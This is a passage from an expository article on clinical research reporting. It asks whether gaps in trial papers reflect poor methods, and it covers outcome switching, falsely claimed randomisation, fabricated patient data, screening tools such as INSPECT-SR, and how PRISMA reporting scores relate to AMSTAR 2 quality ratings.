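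A more ordinary set of trials is less reassuring, because when a paper was unclear about allocation concealment, the protocol usually was too. In *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols*, Pildal, Chan and colleagues (2005) matched published papers with 102 of the protocols that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Concealment was unclear in 96 of the papers. Of the protocols for those trials, 15 (16%) described adequate concealment, one described inadequate concealment, and the other 80 were also unclear.

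Pildal and colleagues also applied looser criteria, which they defined after the fact. Under these criteria, 83 papers were unclear about concealment. The protocols described adequate concealment for 33 of those trials (40%) and inadequate concealment for one, and were unclear for the other 49.

When a protocol made clear whether concealment was adequate, it almost always was, in 15 of 16 trials by the strict criteria and 33 of 34 by the loose ones. This agrees with the cancer studies. But researchers planning to use alternation or an open list are unlikely to tell an ethics committee so, so the trials with vague protocols may well have been worse. Depending on how many of those had adequate concealment, the share of all 96 trials that did could be anywhere from 16% to 99% by the strict criteria. A protocol can clarify an unclear paper only if the protocol itself describes concealment adequately.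 *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the manual to the guideline for trial protocols, cites a Danish study in which more than half of protocols did not.

The oldest study of this question reached the opposite conclusion to Soares and colleagues. In 1986 Liberati, Himel and Chalmers assessed 63 trials of breast cancer treatment from their papers and compared the results with what the principal investigators told them. According to Soares and colleagues, they concluded that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods. That conclusion deserves some weight because investigators have good reason to remember their own trials favourably, and their answers still confirmed the faults. Both studies looked at cancer trials, so the field alone can't explain the disagreement. It more likely comes from who ran the trials. A network with central randomisation will have run sound trials even where it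 reported them badly, whereas some papers from a collection of independent teams will lack detail because the methods were poor.

### Why missing details go with larger effects

Trials with unclear concealment show larger treatment effects, which may seem odd if so many sound trials have poor reports. *Protection against bias in randomised clinical trials and meta-analyses* (Pildal, 2005), a doctoral thesis, reviews studies that compared trials of the same treatment for the same condition, some with adequate concealment according to the report and others without. Four such studies together gave a ratio of odds ratios of 0.70, with a plausible range from 0.62 to 0.80. If the odds of a bad outcome under the new treatment were 0.80 times those under the old one in the trials with adequate reported concealment, they would average 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56 times, in the others. With later studies included,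 Pildal estimates the average exaggeration at about 20%, which is as large as the effect of many real treatments.

Poorly reported trials could show larger effects on average even if most of them were sound. Suppose the knee drug is no better than the old one, and it is tested in ten trials, none of whose reports describes concealment. Seven hospitals used proper envelopes and found no difference. At the other three, nurses steered fitter patients towards the new drug, which made it appear better by 10 percentage points. The average benefit across all ten trials is then 3 points. A reviewer could correctly conclude that the trials as a group exaggerate the drug's effect, but if he called every trial biased, he would be wrong about seven of them.

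Trials whose reports omit details may also have other weaknesses. In a review in the same thesis, Pildal and Peter Gøtzsche examined 21 trials that tested whether intravenous antibodies prevent deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial with the largest significant benefit was unblinded, and its investigators looked at the results 12 times before stopping it early. Repeated looks make it more likely that a trial will stop when the treatment is ahead by chance. Concealment in that trial was adequate, which shows that a trial with one well-described safeguard can still be weak in other ways.

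For the sepsis review, Pildal and Gøtzsche asked the teams behind all 21 trials about their methods, and 13 replied. Because of the replies, they moved four trials into the high-quality group, which required adequate concealment, double blinding with a placebo, and data for an intention-to-treat analysis. No other trials were in that group, so none of the 21 would have qualified on the published reports alone.

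Together, the 21 trials suggested that the treatment cut the risk of death by 23%. In the four high-quality trials, the risk was almost the same with and without the treatment (relative risk 1.02, plausible range 0.84 to 1.24), while in the other 17 it was 39% lower with the treatment. So readers could not tell from the reports which trials were good, and the difference mattered a great deal. But one large trial supplied 624 of the 763 patients in the high-quality group, and many of the other trials were small. Small trials with disappointing results often stay unpublished, which could explain part of the difference. When Pildal and Gøtzsche allowed for trial size, higher quality was still associated with smaller effects, but 21 trials are too few to separate the two explanations with confidence.

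In 429 cancer trials, Mhaskar and colleagues found that effects were 6% larger where concealment was poorly reported, but that the actual quality of concealment had no significant association with the size of the effect. This could mean that omissions are a sign of other problems. A simpler explanation is that, if nearly all the trials had sound concealment, there were too few unsound ones for comparison. Their result for blinding is harder to use. They report that poor reporting of blinding exaggerated effects by 24%, but the ratio they give is 1.24, while the ratio for concealment is 0.94. Ratios on opposite sides of 1 can't both mean exaggeration unless the comparison was reversed for one of them.

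### What readers can infer

Adherence is associated with good conduct, but only weakly. In the rehabilitation trials, the difference was one or two checklist items, and some of that probably resulted from how the trials were rated. A paper that reports 90% of the items may, on average, come from a slightly better trial than one that reports 60%, but this is almost no help to a doctor judging a particular trial.

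Concluding that a trial used a method because its paper describes it is safer than concluding that the trial was flawed because its paper omits a detail. If a paper reports that a central office assigned each patient after enrolment, the trial probably had such an office. *Reporting on blinding in trial protocols and corresponding publications* (Hróbjartsson, Pildal and colleagues, 2009) compared 73 pairs of Danish protocols and papers and found that their accounts of blinding were often inadequate but rarely contradicted each other. This is some reassurance, though the same team usually writes both documents, and some authors do claim methods they never used. An open admission of a bad method, such as having a nurse alternate the drugs, is even safer to believe, since authors gain nothing by inventing it.

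A missing description should make readers less certain about how a trial was run, to a degree that depends on who ran it. Concealment was probably fine if the trial was run by a network with central randomisation, but it could have been adequate or inadequate if the team is unknown. Readers can still follow Vlassov's advice to rely only on what authors clearly state, as long as they don't claim that a trial was badly run just because they decline to trust it. Soares and colleagues recommend reading the protocol and contacting the investigators, which changed the status of four of the 21 trials in the sepsis review.

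Excluding every trial with a reporting gap also means losing data. In another part of her thesis, Pildal reanalysed reviews that had pooled trials and reached a favourable conclusion about a treatment, this time using only the trials with adequate concealment. Two-thirds of the conclusions lost their statistical support. In some, the estimated benefit shrank, as expected if the excluded trials were biased, but part of the loss of support came from having fewer patients to analyse.

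## Papers that report the right things about unsound or invented work

In the cancer network that Soares and colleagues studied, authors left sound methods out of their papers. Authors can also do the opposite and include a required statement when the work behind it was weak, differed from the description or never took place. A rater comparing the paper with a checklist will still mark the item as met. Someone has to check a record outside the paper to find the fault.

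### Weak designs, fully described

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits about 10,000 people in the United States every two years, interviews and examines them, and runs laboratory tests. Researchers can download the results with ready-made software. The 2021–2023 survey had over 700 variables, so an author can pick one, such as a vitamin level, and test whether it is associated with an illness, such as depression.

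Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers of this kind in 147 journals. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts to authors) account for part of the increase. Their evidence is the papers' timing and similarity, and they don't attribute any single paper to a mill.

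Such a paper may contain real data and correct statistics, but reading the papers together reveals a problem. Twenty-eight of them linked depression to a factor such as blood cadmium, muscle mass or vitamin C intake, and none allowed for the other tests. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the 28 results for multiple testing, only 13 remained statistically significant.

That number depends on the correction. Suchak and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which is strict because it allows for related variables. Under the more common Benjamini–Hochberg method, all 28 results would have stayed significant, because they all had p-values below 0.05 before correction. But neither calculation includes the tests that researchers ran and never published, and these could matter more. Someone who tests 700 variables that have nothing to do with depression can expect about 35 of them to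 look significant by chance.

Authors also chose which years of the survey to analyse. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only part of the data available. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues could not tell whether the authors had good reasons for their choices or had tried several periods and kept the one that gave a result.

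*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that repeated other work, testing the same pair of variables as at least one other paper. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

These faults came to light through two outside records, the other papers and the survey's own list of the years in which it collected each variable. The STROBE checklist for observational studies includes an item on relevant dates, and "2017–2020" is a complete and truthful answer to it. An item that made authors list the available years and justify leaving any out would reveal more. An item on discarded tests would work only if authors admitted to them. The *Journal of Global Health* has written a reporting guideline for studies of open datasets, *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines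 for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, partly to keep out paper mills and duplicate publications. It may prompt honest authors to explain their choices, but a paper mill can fill in the new items as easily as the old ones.

The publisher Frontiers, whose journals carried 22% of the 341 papers, no longer relies on what authors report and now requires such studies to add new experiments or data from the authors' own institution. It introduced the rule in mid-2024 for Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure such as body weight, and extended it to NHANES in May 2025. *Cutting through fast-churn science* (Frontiers, 2025) reports that the publisher had since rejected 5,513 Mendelian randomisation manuscripts and 1,382 based on NHANES. Simone Ragavooloo, one of its integrity managers, says that authors trying to stay within the rules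 produce "technically compliant but low-quality work". *Advancing research integrity in 2025* (Vicario, 2026), by the publisher's director of research integrity, likewise describes studies that "technically meet publication requirements".

By a later, higher count, Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 simple analyses of public data in 2025, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES. These figures come from 康 (2026), *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Taiwanese summary of a report by the news site MedPage Today.

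All these numbers come from Frontiers itself. They count manuscripts that did not meet a rule about new data, so they don't show how many were unsound. A careful study using NHANES alone would also have failed. Frontiers also reports that submissions of Mendelian randomisation studies fell by 61% in the first month, but researchers may have sent their studies to other publishers instead.

### Outcomes changed without saying so

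Suppose the knee trial's protocol named pain at twelve weeks as the main outcome. The drugs relieved pain equally well, so the authors presented walking unaided at six weeks as the main outcome instead. Every number in the paper could be correct. But a trial of a useless drug that measures 14 unrelated outcomes has a 51% chance of finding at least one that looks significant, so authors who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results will often have a significant result to report.

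Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for such changes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. The team took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, from a public trial register. They then searched the paper for each outcome, which took one to seven hours per trial. When authors declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, because CONSORT allows disclosed changes.

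In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the team found at least one undeclared discrepancy. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying that these were unplanned. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Public protocol from before the trial | Trials with discrepancies | Letters published |
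|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 20 | 0 |

The 87% includes trials whose papers left out only a minor outcome, and the team deliberately did not judge whether any change could harm patients. The 13 trials (19%) whose papers omitted at least one planned primary outcome entirely are more worrying. Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review that covered eight studies of how such switches affected statistical significance. Switching had favoured significant results in half the trials.

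Editors at *Annals* objected that registers are often vague or out of date, and wrote of planning outcomes in advance that "it is not an altar at which to worship". Their point about registers has some merit for their own journal, where the team found no public protocols that predated the trials and had to rely on register entries. But it can't explain the results at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where only three of the 22 trials lacked such a protocol, so at least 17 of the 20 trials with discrepancies had one.

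The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Its editors also suggested that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol themselves. Both they and the editors of *JAMA* blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, although authors had found room for hundreds of unplanned ones. *JAMA* regarded errors in registers as a matter for the people who run them. When the *New England Journal* did dispute specific findings, its editors mistook a measurement four weeks after treatment for one in the fourth week of treatment. (The team acknowledged two coding errors of its own among 756 discrepancies.)

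Item 6b of the 2010 CONSORT checklist already covered "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". But if a paper doesn't mention a change, a rater can't detect it from the paper alone and may well mark the item as not applicable. The items on registration and the protocol are more useful because they show a reader where to find the original plan, though someone still has to spend hours comparing it with the paper.

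### Methods claimed and not used

An author can also say that a trial was randomised when it was not. Wu, Li and colleagues checked such claims by telephone in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009). They collected 3,137 papers on 20 common diseases, published in Chinese journals between 1994 and mid-2005, whose authors described their trials as randomised. They set aside 83 that had appeared in several versions. For the other 3,054, trained interviewers tried to contact the authors and ask how they had assigned patients. The interviewers could not reach the authors for 735 papers, and for another 84 the authors refused to answer.

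Of the remaining 2,235 trials, only 207 (9.3%) had used a random number table, a calculator or a computer, as Wu and colleagues required. Their headline figure of 6.8% comes from dividing the same 207 by all 3,054 papers, which treats every trial without an interview as not randomised. (The paper attaches each percentage to the wrong total.)

Most of the authors had made an honest mistake. Wu and colleagues judged that 1,913 did not understand what randomisation requires, and that 115 understood it but called their trials randomised anyway. The second number may be too low, because people admit confusion more readily than dishonesty.

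Supervision mattered here, as it did in the American cancer networks. Every trial done to get a new drug approved, which China's drug regulator had to license beforehand, was properly randomised. Researchers at university hospitals had properly randomised 128 of 683 trials (19%), and those at smaller hospitals 24 of 1,903 (1%). *Cochrane: the unfinished symphony of research synthesis* gives 56% for university hospitals, a figure that appears in the Chinese study's abstract but does not match the counts in its text.

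The standard was strict in excluding trials in which researchers tossed a coin in front of the patient, but lenient in that interviewers had to accept an author's word that a computer had generated the list. Memory is also unreliable. In *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics*, another telephone study of Chinese trials, authors gave answers such as "I don't remember clearly, but I suppose so." The 9.3% figure is for trials published in Chinese-language journals two or three decades ago and should not be applied to trials elsewhere or today.

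CONSORT asks papers to name their method of randomisation, and this item could have exposed many of these trials. According to Wu and colleagues, most of the papers did not describe randomisation adequately, and offered little more than the word "random". Authors who sincerely believed that alternating patients is random would probably have revealed the mistake if required to name their method. The item would not have stopped the 115 authors who knew their method was not random, since they could just as easily have written "computer-generated". The study is also weaker evidence against trusting detailed descriptions of randomisation, because so many of the papers gave only a bare claim.

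### Invented data

Papers with false data are the hardest to catch, since an author who invents patients can also invent a statistician who generated the random sequence and a nurse who opened the envelopes in order. The article on Cochrane describes a review that had found that high doses of the drug mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. The reviewers had to rewrite it after an investigation could not confirm that three of the included trials had taken place.

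In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who edits for the journal, assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He coloured repeated values, looked for sequences that recurred within a column, and recalculated the averages and tests in the manuscript. He counted data as false if he found copied figures or rows, impossible values or wrong calculations, and he called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough that he no longer trusted it.

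| | With patient data (153 trials) | Without patient data (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups differed because Carlisle at first asked for spreadsheets only when something had made him suspicious, and from early 2019 the journal routinely asked for them from seven countries that submitted many trials. Comparing all submissions before and after that change avoids part of this problem. The share in which he found false data rose from 12 of 314 (4%) to 61 of 212 (29%). Among trials from mainland China, the largest source of submissions, it rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49, so a change in the mix of countries can't be the main reason for the increase. Seeing the spreadsheets evidently helped him find much more of the false data.

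The exact percentages are less certain because they rest on one man's judgement. Carlisle knew where each trial came from, and he acknowledges that he may have looked harder at submissions from China and Egypt. He also missed problems. He did not notice repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. The journal published another trial after five revisions and then asked for its spreadsheet. When Carlisle sorted the patients by age, height and weight, he found copied blocks of data.

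Carlisle could catch a few false trials from the manuscript alone. One reported 32 results as numbers of patients out of 100, and every number was even. A standard test of summary data flags trials in which the groups' average age, weight and so on are too far apart, or too close together, to be the work of chance. At the threshold Carlisle considered, it would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024), a later study of submissions to the same journal, also found that identifying problematic trials often depends on patient data. The problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but Bramley could not otherwise reliably tell them from the rest.

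Some of these papers were published despite having been rejected. Journals later published 24 of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data, including 15 he had judged to be zombies. *Anaesthesia* published three of the 24, two of them after the authors had corrected what he considered minor, honest errors.

CONSORT 2025 has an item on where others can get a trial's data, and an editor who follows up the answer may obtain a spreadsheet that exposes fraud. But authors can satisfy the item by writing that the data are unavailable. Other required statements have the same weakness. Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026) notes that many journals make authors sign that they "had full access to all the data in the study". The signature does not show that they looked at the data, or even that they could. Carlisle recalls two COVID-19 papers whose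 authors retracted them because all but one had no access to the patient data, which a company called Surgisphere held.

### Judging trust without the patient data

People who write systematic reviews seldom have spreadsheets, and their usual risk-of-bias tools are not designed to detect false data and fail to do so, according to Cochrane (2026). A reviewer using such a tool asks whether the methods described would give a fair result, and largely assumes that the researchers used those methods.

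Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, offer reviewers a separate tool for deciding whether to believe a trial at all. The developers began with 76 possible checks, surveyed experts in two rounds, and settled on 21. Reviewers using them ask, for example:

- whether the journal has retracted the paper, or other papers by the same team
- whether the researchers registered the trial late, or registered something different
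- whether they could plausibly have recruited so many patients with the staff and time they had
- whether the results are arithmetically possible

The last of these needs only the paper. If 20 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 cannot be right.

Wilkinson and colleagues leave adherence to reporting standards out of the tool. Reviewers judge each of four areas, and then the whole trial, as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. They do not add up the answers, so one decisive problem, such as a retraction, can outweigh any number of satisfactory answers. The developers advise excluding trials with serious concerns and testing how much the review's findings depend on trials with some concerns. They also warn that a rating of serious concerns is not an accusation of fraud, because an honest error can do as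 much damage to a trial as fraud.

Excluding untrustworthy trials can change what a review concludes. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a project in which reviewers applied an earlier screening tool to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. They judged that 95 of the trials (25%) should be excluded, and excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. Carlisle reported a similar figure, 26%, for trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* with spreadsheets of patient data. Wilkinson and colleagues cite this as the figure for all submitted trials, which was 8%. That is probably too low, because Carlisle saw no patient data for most of them.

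Nobody yet knows how many false trials the new tool detects or how many sound ones it wrongly flags. Forty people tested a draft, taking a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 thought their own judgements reasonable, which is weak evidence that they were right. The developers advise against checking those judgements against retractions, because journals fail to retract many bad papers. They also concede that a forger could use the published list of checks to make a fake more convincing, perhaps with a language model's help. They expect the tool to deter or expose many more fakes than it helps to create, but do not yet have data on this.

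## PRISMA and the quality of systematic reviews

PRISMA is the guideline for reporting systematic reviews, and AMSTAR 2 is a separate instrument for judging how well a review was done. Several teams have scored the same reviews on both PRISMA and a version of AMSTAR, so researchers can compare the quality of a review's reporting with the quality of its methods.

### From the question to the pooled result

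Suppose a team wants to know whether a new knee drug gets patients walking sooner than the usual one. It first decides which patients, drugs and outcomes to consider. It then searches databases and trial registers and picks out the trials that fit. It extracts each trial's results and judges the risk of bias. Finally, it combines the results, often in a meta-analysis, which pools them into one estimate.

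Each step of a systematic review can distort the answer. If trials that favour a drug appear in well-known journals and disappointing ones in obscure journals, a narrow search will find mostly the favourable ones. A reviewer working alone may discard an eligible trial by mistake without anyone noticing.

Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, set out the current list of 27 items, which replaced a 2009 version. They write that reviewers should not use the list to assess how well a review was conducted, and they refer readers to other tools for that. One of those tools comes from Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*. It has 16 questions, and the developers regard seven of them as critical to whether a review's conclusions are valid. (David Moher, who led the work on the first PRISMA statement, is an author of both papers.)

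| Step | What authors report under PRISMA 2020 | What appraisers judge with AMSTAR 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Where to find the registration and protocol, or a statement that there was none (item 24) | Whether the authors set their methods in advance and justified changes (item 2, critical) |
| Question | The objectives and the criteria for including studies (items 4 and 5) | Whether these cover patients, treatment, comparison and outcome (item 1) |
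| Search | Every source, the date of the last search and the full search strategy (items 6 and 7) | Whether the search was comprehensive (item 4, critical) |
| Selection | How many people screened each record, and whether they worked independently (item 8) | Whether at least two people selected the studies (item 5) |
| Exclusions | Studies that looked eligible but were left out, with reasons (item 16b) | Whether the authors listed and justified the exclusions (item 7, critical) |
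| Appraisal | How the authors assessed risk of bias, and their judgement of each study (items 11 and 18) | Whether the method was satisfactory (item 9, critical) and the interpretation took account of the bias (item 13, critical) |
| Synthesis | The methods, the reasons for choosing them and the results (items 13 and 20) | Whether any meta-analysis used appropriate methods (item 11, critical) |
| Missing results | How the authors looked for bias from unpublished results, and what they found (items 14 and 21) | Whether they investigated this adequately and discussed its likely effect (item 15, critical) |

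Suppose the knee team searched one database for the drug's brand name. If it reports the search term, the database and the date, it has fully reported its search. An appraiser using AMSTAR 2 should still mark the search as inadequate, because the search would miss trials that use only the drug's chemical name. Full reporting lets the appraiser see this fault.

PRISMA and AMSTAR 2 differ even more on protocols. The knee team can meet PRISMA's item by writing that it did not register the review or prepare a protocol, but without a protocol the review would fail the matching question in AMSTAR 2.

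Under the EQUATOR Network's guidance on item 14, authors should name the method they used to assess missing results and say how many reviewers applied it. A common method is the funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its precision, which may look lopsided if small trials with disappointing results stayed unpublished. Shea and colleagues say the plot needs at least ten studies to show this. If the knee team found four trials, drew the plot and reported that it looked symmetrical, it would have met PRISMA's requirement but learned almost nothing about missing trials.

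Shea and colleagues strongly advise against adding up the answers, since a total can hide a serious weakness. They suggest rating confidence in a review as "low" if it has one critical flaw and "critically low" if it has more than one. The knee team could therefore report every PRISMA item and its review could still get the lowest rating, because the narrow search and the missing protocol are both critical flaws.

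AMSTAR 2 also has limits as a measure of conduct. Appraisers must answer "no" if the authors give no information, so a review in which two people selected the studies fails the question about study selection if it doesn't report that they did. Seven of the 16 questions ask whether the authors stated, explained, listed, described or reported something. Shea and colleagues accept that a critical flaw may disappear once the authors supply more information. They also did not extensively validate the revised tool, although most ratings by their three pairs of appraisers agreed at least moderately.

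### Reviews scored on both lists

Tunis and colleagues (2013) scored 130 reviews from major radiology journals on the 2009 PRISMA list and the original AMSTAR. The reviews averaged 21.8 of 27 on PRISMA and 7.2 of 11 on AMSTAR. The correlation between the two scores was 0.86, where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly.

Other teams also found a clear association between PRISMA scores and methodological quality. *A systematic review of the quality of distal radius systematic reviews* covered 41 reviews on wrist fractures and found a correlation of 0.83. *Is the Best Evidence Good Enough* scored 217 meta-analyses on depression and reported an R² of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. The newest study, *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines* (2025), found that reviews on low back pain with better AMSTAR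 2 ratings also had higher PRISMA scores.

*Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews and meta-analysis with protocols*, a smaller study of reviews on type 2 diabetes, used AMSTAR 2 and found a weaker correlation of 0.56. Most of these reviews had high PRISMA scores, yet the overwhelming majority were rated "critically low" on AMSTAR 2. A correlation shows only that better-reported reviews tend to rank higher on quality than other reviews, not that their quality is good.

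Some of those low ratings may reflect poor reporting. Leaving out the list of excluded studies counts as a critical flaw, even if the team searched thoroughly and appraised its trials well, and reviews seldom include the list. Fewer than a fifth of the depression meta-analyses met the corresponding AMSTAR item, as did only one of the 22 reviews assessed in *Evaluating the Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses About Breast Augmentation*.

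### How much of the correlation comes from shared items

Some AMSTAR and PRISMA items nearly duplicate each other. In *A systematic review of the quality of conduct and reporting*, which covers paediatric surgery, 15.9% of reviews met AMSTAR's item on planning the review in advance and 13.3% met PRISMA's item on the protocol and registration. A review that fails one will usually fail the other, which raises the correlation between the two total scores.

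A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose authors meet every item equally often, and that meeting one item says nothing about meeting another, except where an item has an exact duplicate on the other list. Then:

correlation = duplicated items ÷ √(items on one list × items on the other)

If six of AMSTAR's 11 items duplicated items among PRISMA's 27, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of 6 ÷ √297, or 0.35. If all 11 did, the correlation would be 0.64. The correlations of 0.75 to 0.86 are higher, so duplicates alone probably can't explain them. Reviews that do well on some items must also tend to do well on others.

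That could be because careful teams both conduct and describe their reviews well, or because, as with trials, appraisers can credit only what authors describe. Shea and colleagues themselves warn that good reporting may reflect the authors' ability to write clearly more than how they conducted the review.

The raters may also add to the correlation. In *Is Quality and Completeness of Reporting of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (van der Pol, McInnes and colleagues, 2015), which used nearly the same radiology reviews as Tunis and colleagues, the same two trainee radiologists scored each review on both lists. A rater who forms a good impression of a paper may be generous on both. In the wrist study, two raters using AMSTAR agreed less closely (0.65) than AMSTAR scores agreed with PRISMA scores (0.83), although with 41 reviews the difference could be due to chance.

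Some evidence suggests that careful teams do better work as well as describe it better. In *Association of Use of GRADE, Protocol Registration, and Journal Impact Factor*, Tsuge, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) scored 219 reviews from rehabilitation journals. Reviews that used GRADE, a method for rating how certain a body of evidence is, met about 2.5 more AMSTAR 2 items than the others, after adjustment for registration and other features, even though no AMSTAR 2 item covers certainty. But GRADE requires its users to consider risk of bias, which several AMSTAR 2 items do cover, so the two still partly overlap.

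A better test would use evidence from outside the paper, as Soares and colleagues did for cancer trials. Researchers could rerun the searches to see how many eligible trials each review team missed, or compare the published methods with the protocol and screening records. Without such a check, we can't tell from the correlations how much of the apparent quality comes from good writing.

### "Conducted according to PRISMA"

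Many authors write that they conducted their review according to PRISMA. Readers learn little from this, because PRISMA does not prescribe how to conduct a review. A team can follow it whether one person or three selected the studies, as long as the team reports the number.

Caulley, Catalá-López and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines of health research studies are frequently used inappropriately*, counted how often authors use reporting guidelines for their intended purpose. They took a random sample of 50 papers citing each of four guidelines and classed a citation as appropriate if the authors had used the guideline to report their work. Of the 50 systematic reviews citing PRISMA, 11 had used it appropriately and 36 had not. One of the 36 had used it to assess quality, leaving 35 that treated it as a guide to methods. Of the 50 trials citing CONSORT, 32 had used it appropriately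 and seven had not.

These counts depend on how authors worded a sentence. Someone who writes "conducted according to PRISMA" may have consulted a methods handbook and used PRISMA only for writing up. Page and colleagues also encourage authors to know the items while planning a review, so that they record what they will later need to report. The sample shows widespread confusion about what PRISMA is for, but it does not show that 35 teams used poor methods.

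Reviewers have misused STROBE, the reporting guideline for observational studies, to assess the quality of studies. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* says that it is not an instrument for evaluating quality. *Uses and misuses of the STROBE statement* (da Costa, Cevallos and colleagues, 2011) found that 10 of 19 systematic reviews citing STROBE had used it that way, whereas 26 of 32 observational studies had used it appropriately. Caulley and colleagues put the misuse among systematic reviews at 79%, apparently because they also counted reviews that used STROBE to rate the quality of reporting.

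Citing PRISMA is also a poor guide to whether authors followed it. In the rehabilitation sample, reviews whose authors said they had used PRISMA 2020 met 0.45 more PRISMA items than the others after adjustment, with a plausible range from 0.54 fewer to 1.45 more. The two groups showed practically no difference on AMSTAR 2. *Evaluation of the Endorsement of the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews* (Panic, Leoncini and colleagues, 2013) likewise found no link between citing PRISMA and either score. The breast augmentation study found higher AMSTAR scores among reviews that adhered to PRISMA, but it included only 22 reviews. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) examined 222 reviews published since January 2022. Of these, 67 had used PRISMA 2020, and none of the 222 adhered to it completely.

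### Reviews that nobody needed

The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016) that many reviews were pointless, even when they were complete and competently done. The number of systematic reviews published each year had grown about 28-fold between 1991 and 2014, far faster than the medical literature as a whole. On many questions, several teams had pooled largely the same trials. He counted 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression published between 2007 and 2014, many by authors with ties to industry. He also criticised the many meta-analyses of genetic associations that pooled results from an outdated and unreliable type of study. By his rough estimate, only 3% of meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful.

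That 3% depends heavily on his judgement of what is useful, and some repetition has value. A second team may catch an error in the first review, and an old review needs updating when new trials appear. But repetition is much harder to justify when the twentieth team adds no trials and doesn't examine why earlier teams disagreed. Matthew Page and David Moher, who later co-wrote PRISMA 2020, broadly shared his concern in a commentary replying to him in the same journal issue.

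PRISMA can help a little to reduce duplicated work. Under item 3, authors describe the rationale for their review in the context of existing knowledge, and *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends explaining why a new review was necessary if similar ones exist. Registration lets other teams see that a review is already under way. If authors share their extracted data and code under item 27, the next team can update the review without starting again. Page and colleagues list this reuse as one benefit of complete reporting.

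But authors can satisfy item 3 with a weak reason. The knee team might truthfully write that no earlier review included a trial published last month, even if that trial had 12 patients and could not change the pooled result. A rater would mark the rationale as reported. AMSTAR 2 would not reveal the problem either, because none of its 16 questions covers whether the review was needed. An editor or funder would have to look up the earlier reviews and judge what another could add, preferably before the team starts work.

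## How authors fill in the checklists they must submit

Adherence scores come from raters outside the research team who read the paper, but authors fill in submitted checklists themselves. A few researchers have compared the authors' answers with what the papers contain.

### What a page number claims

When an author reporting the knee trial enters "6" beside the checklist item on allocation concealment, she claims only that page 6 discusses it. She may not have checked whether the description is as full as the CONSORT manual requires.

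The page numbers authors enter on a checklist may be wrong by the time readers see them. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) note that authors don't update the checklist after peer reviewers ask for additions and typesetters rearrange the text.

Many journals ask for the checklist at first submission. The Nature journals made a checklist compulsory for life sciences papers in May 2013 and asked for it when authors revised their manuscripts, according to *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research*. The study's assessors judged the published papers without seeing the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether the answers were true.

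### Forms compared with papers

Blanco and colleagues examined the submitted checklists for a random sample of 12 randomised trials published between January 2016 and June 2017 in *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLoS One*. These journals require a CONSORT checklist and publish it with the paper.

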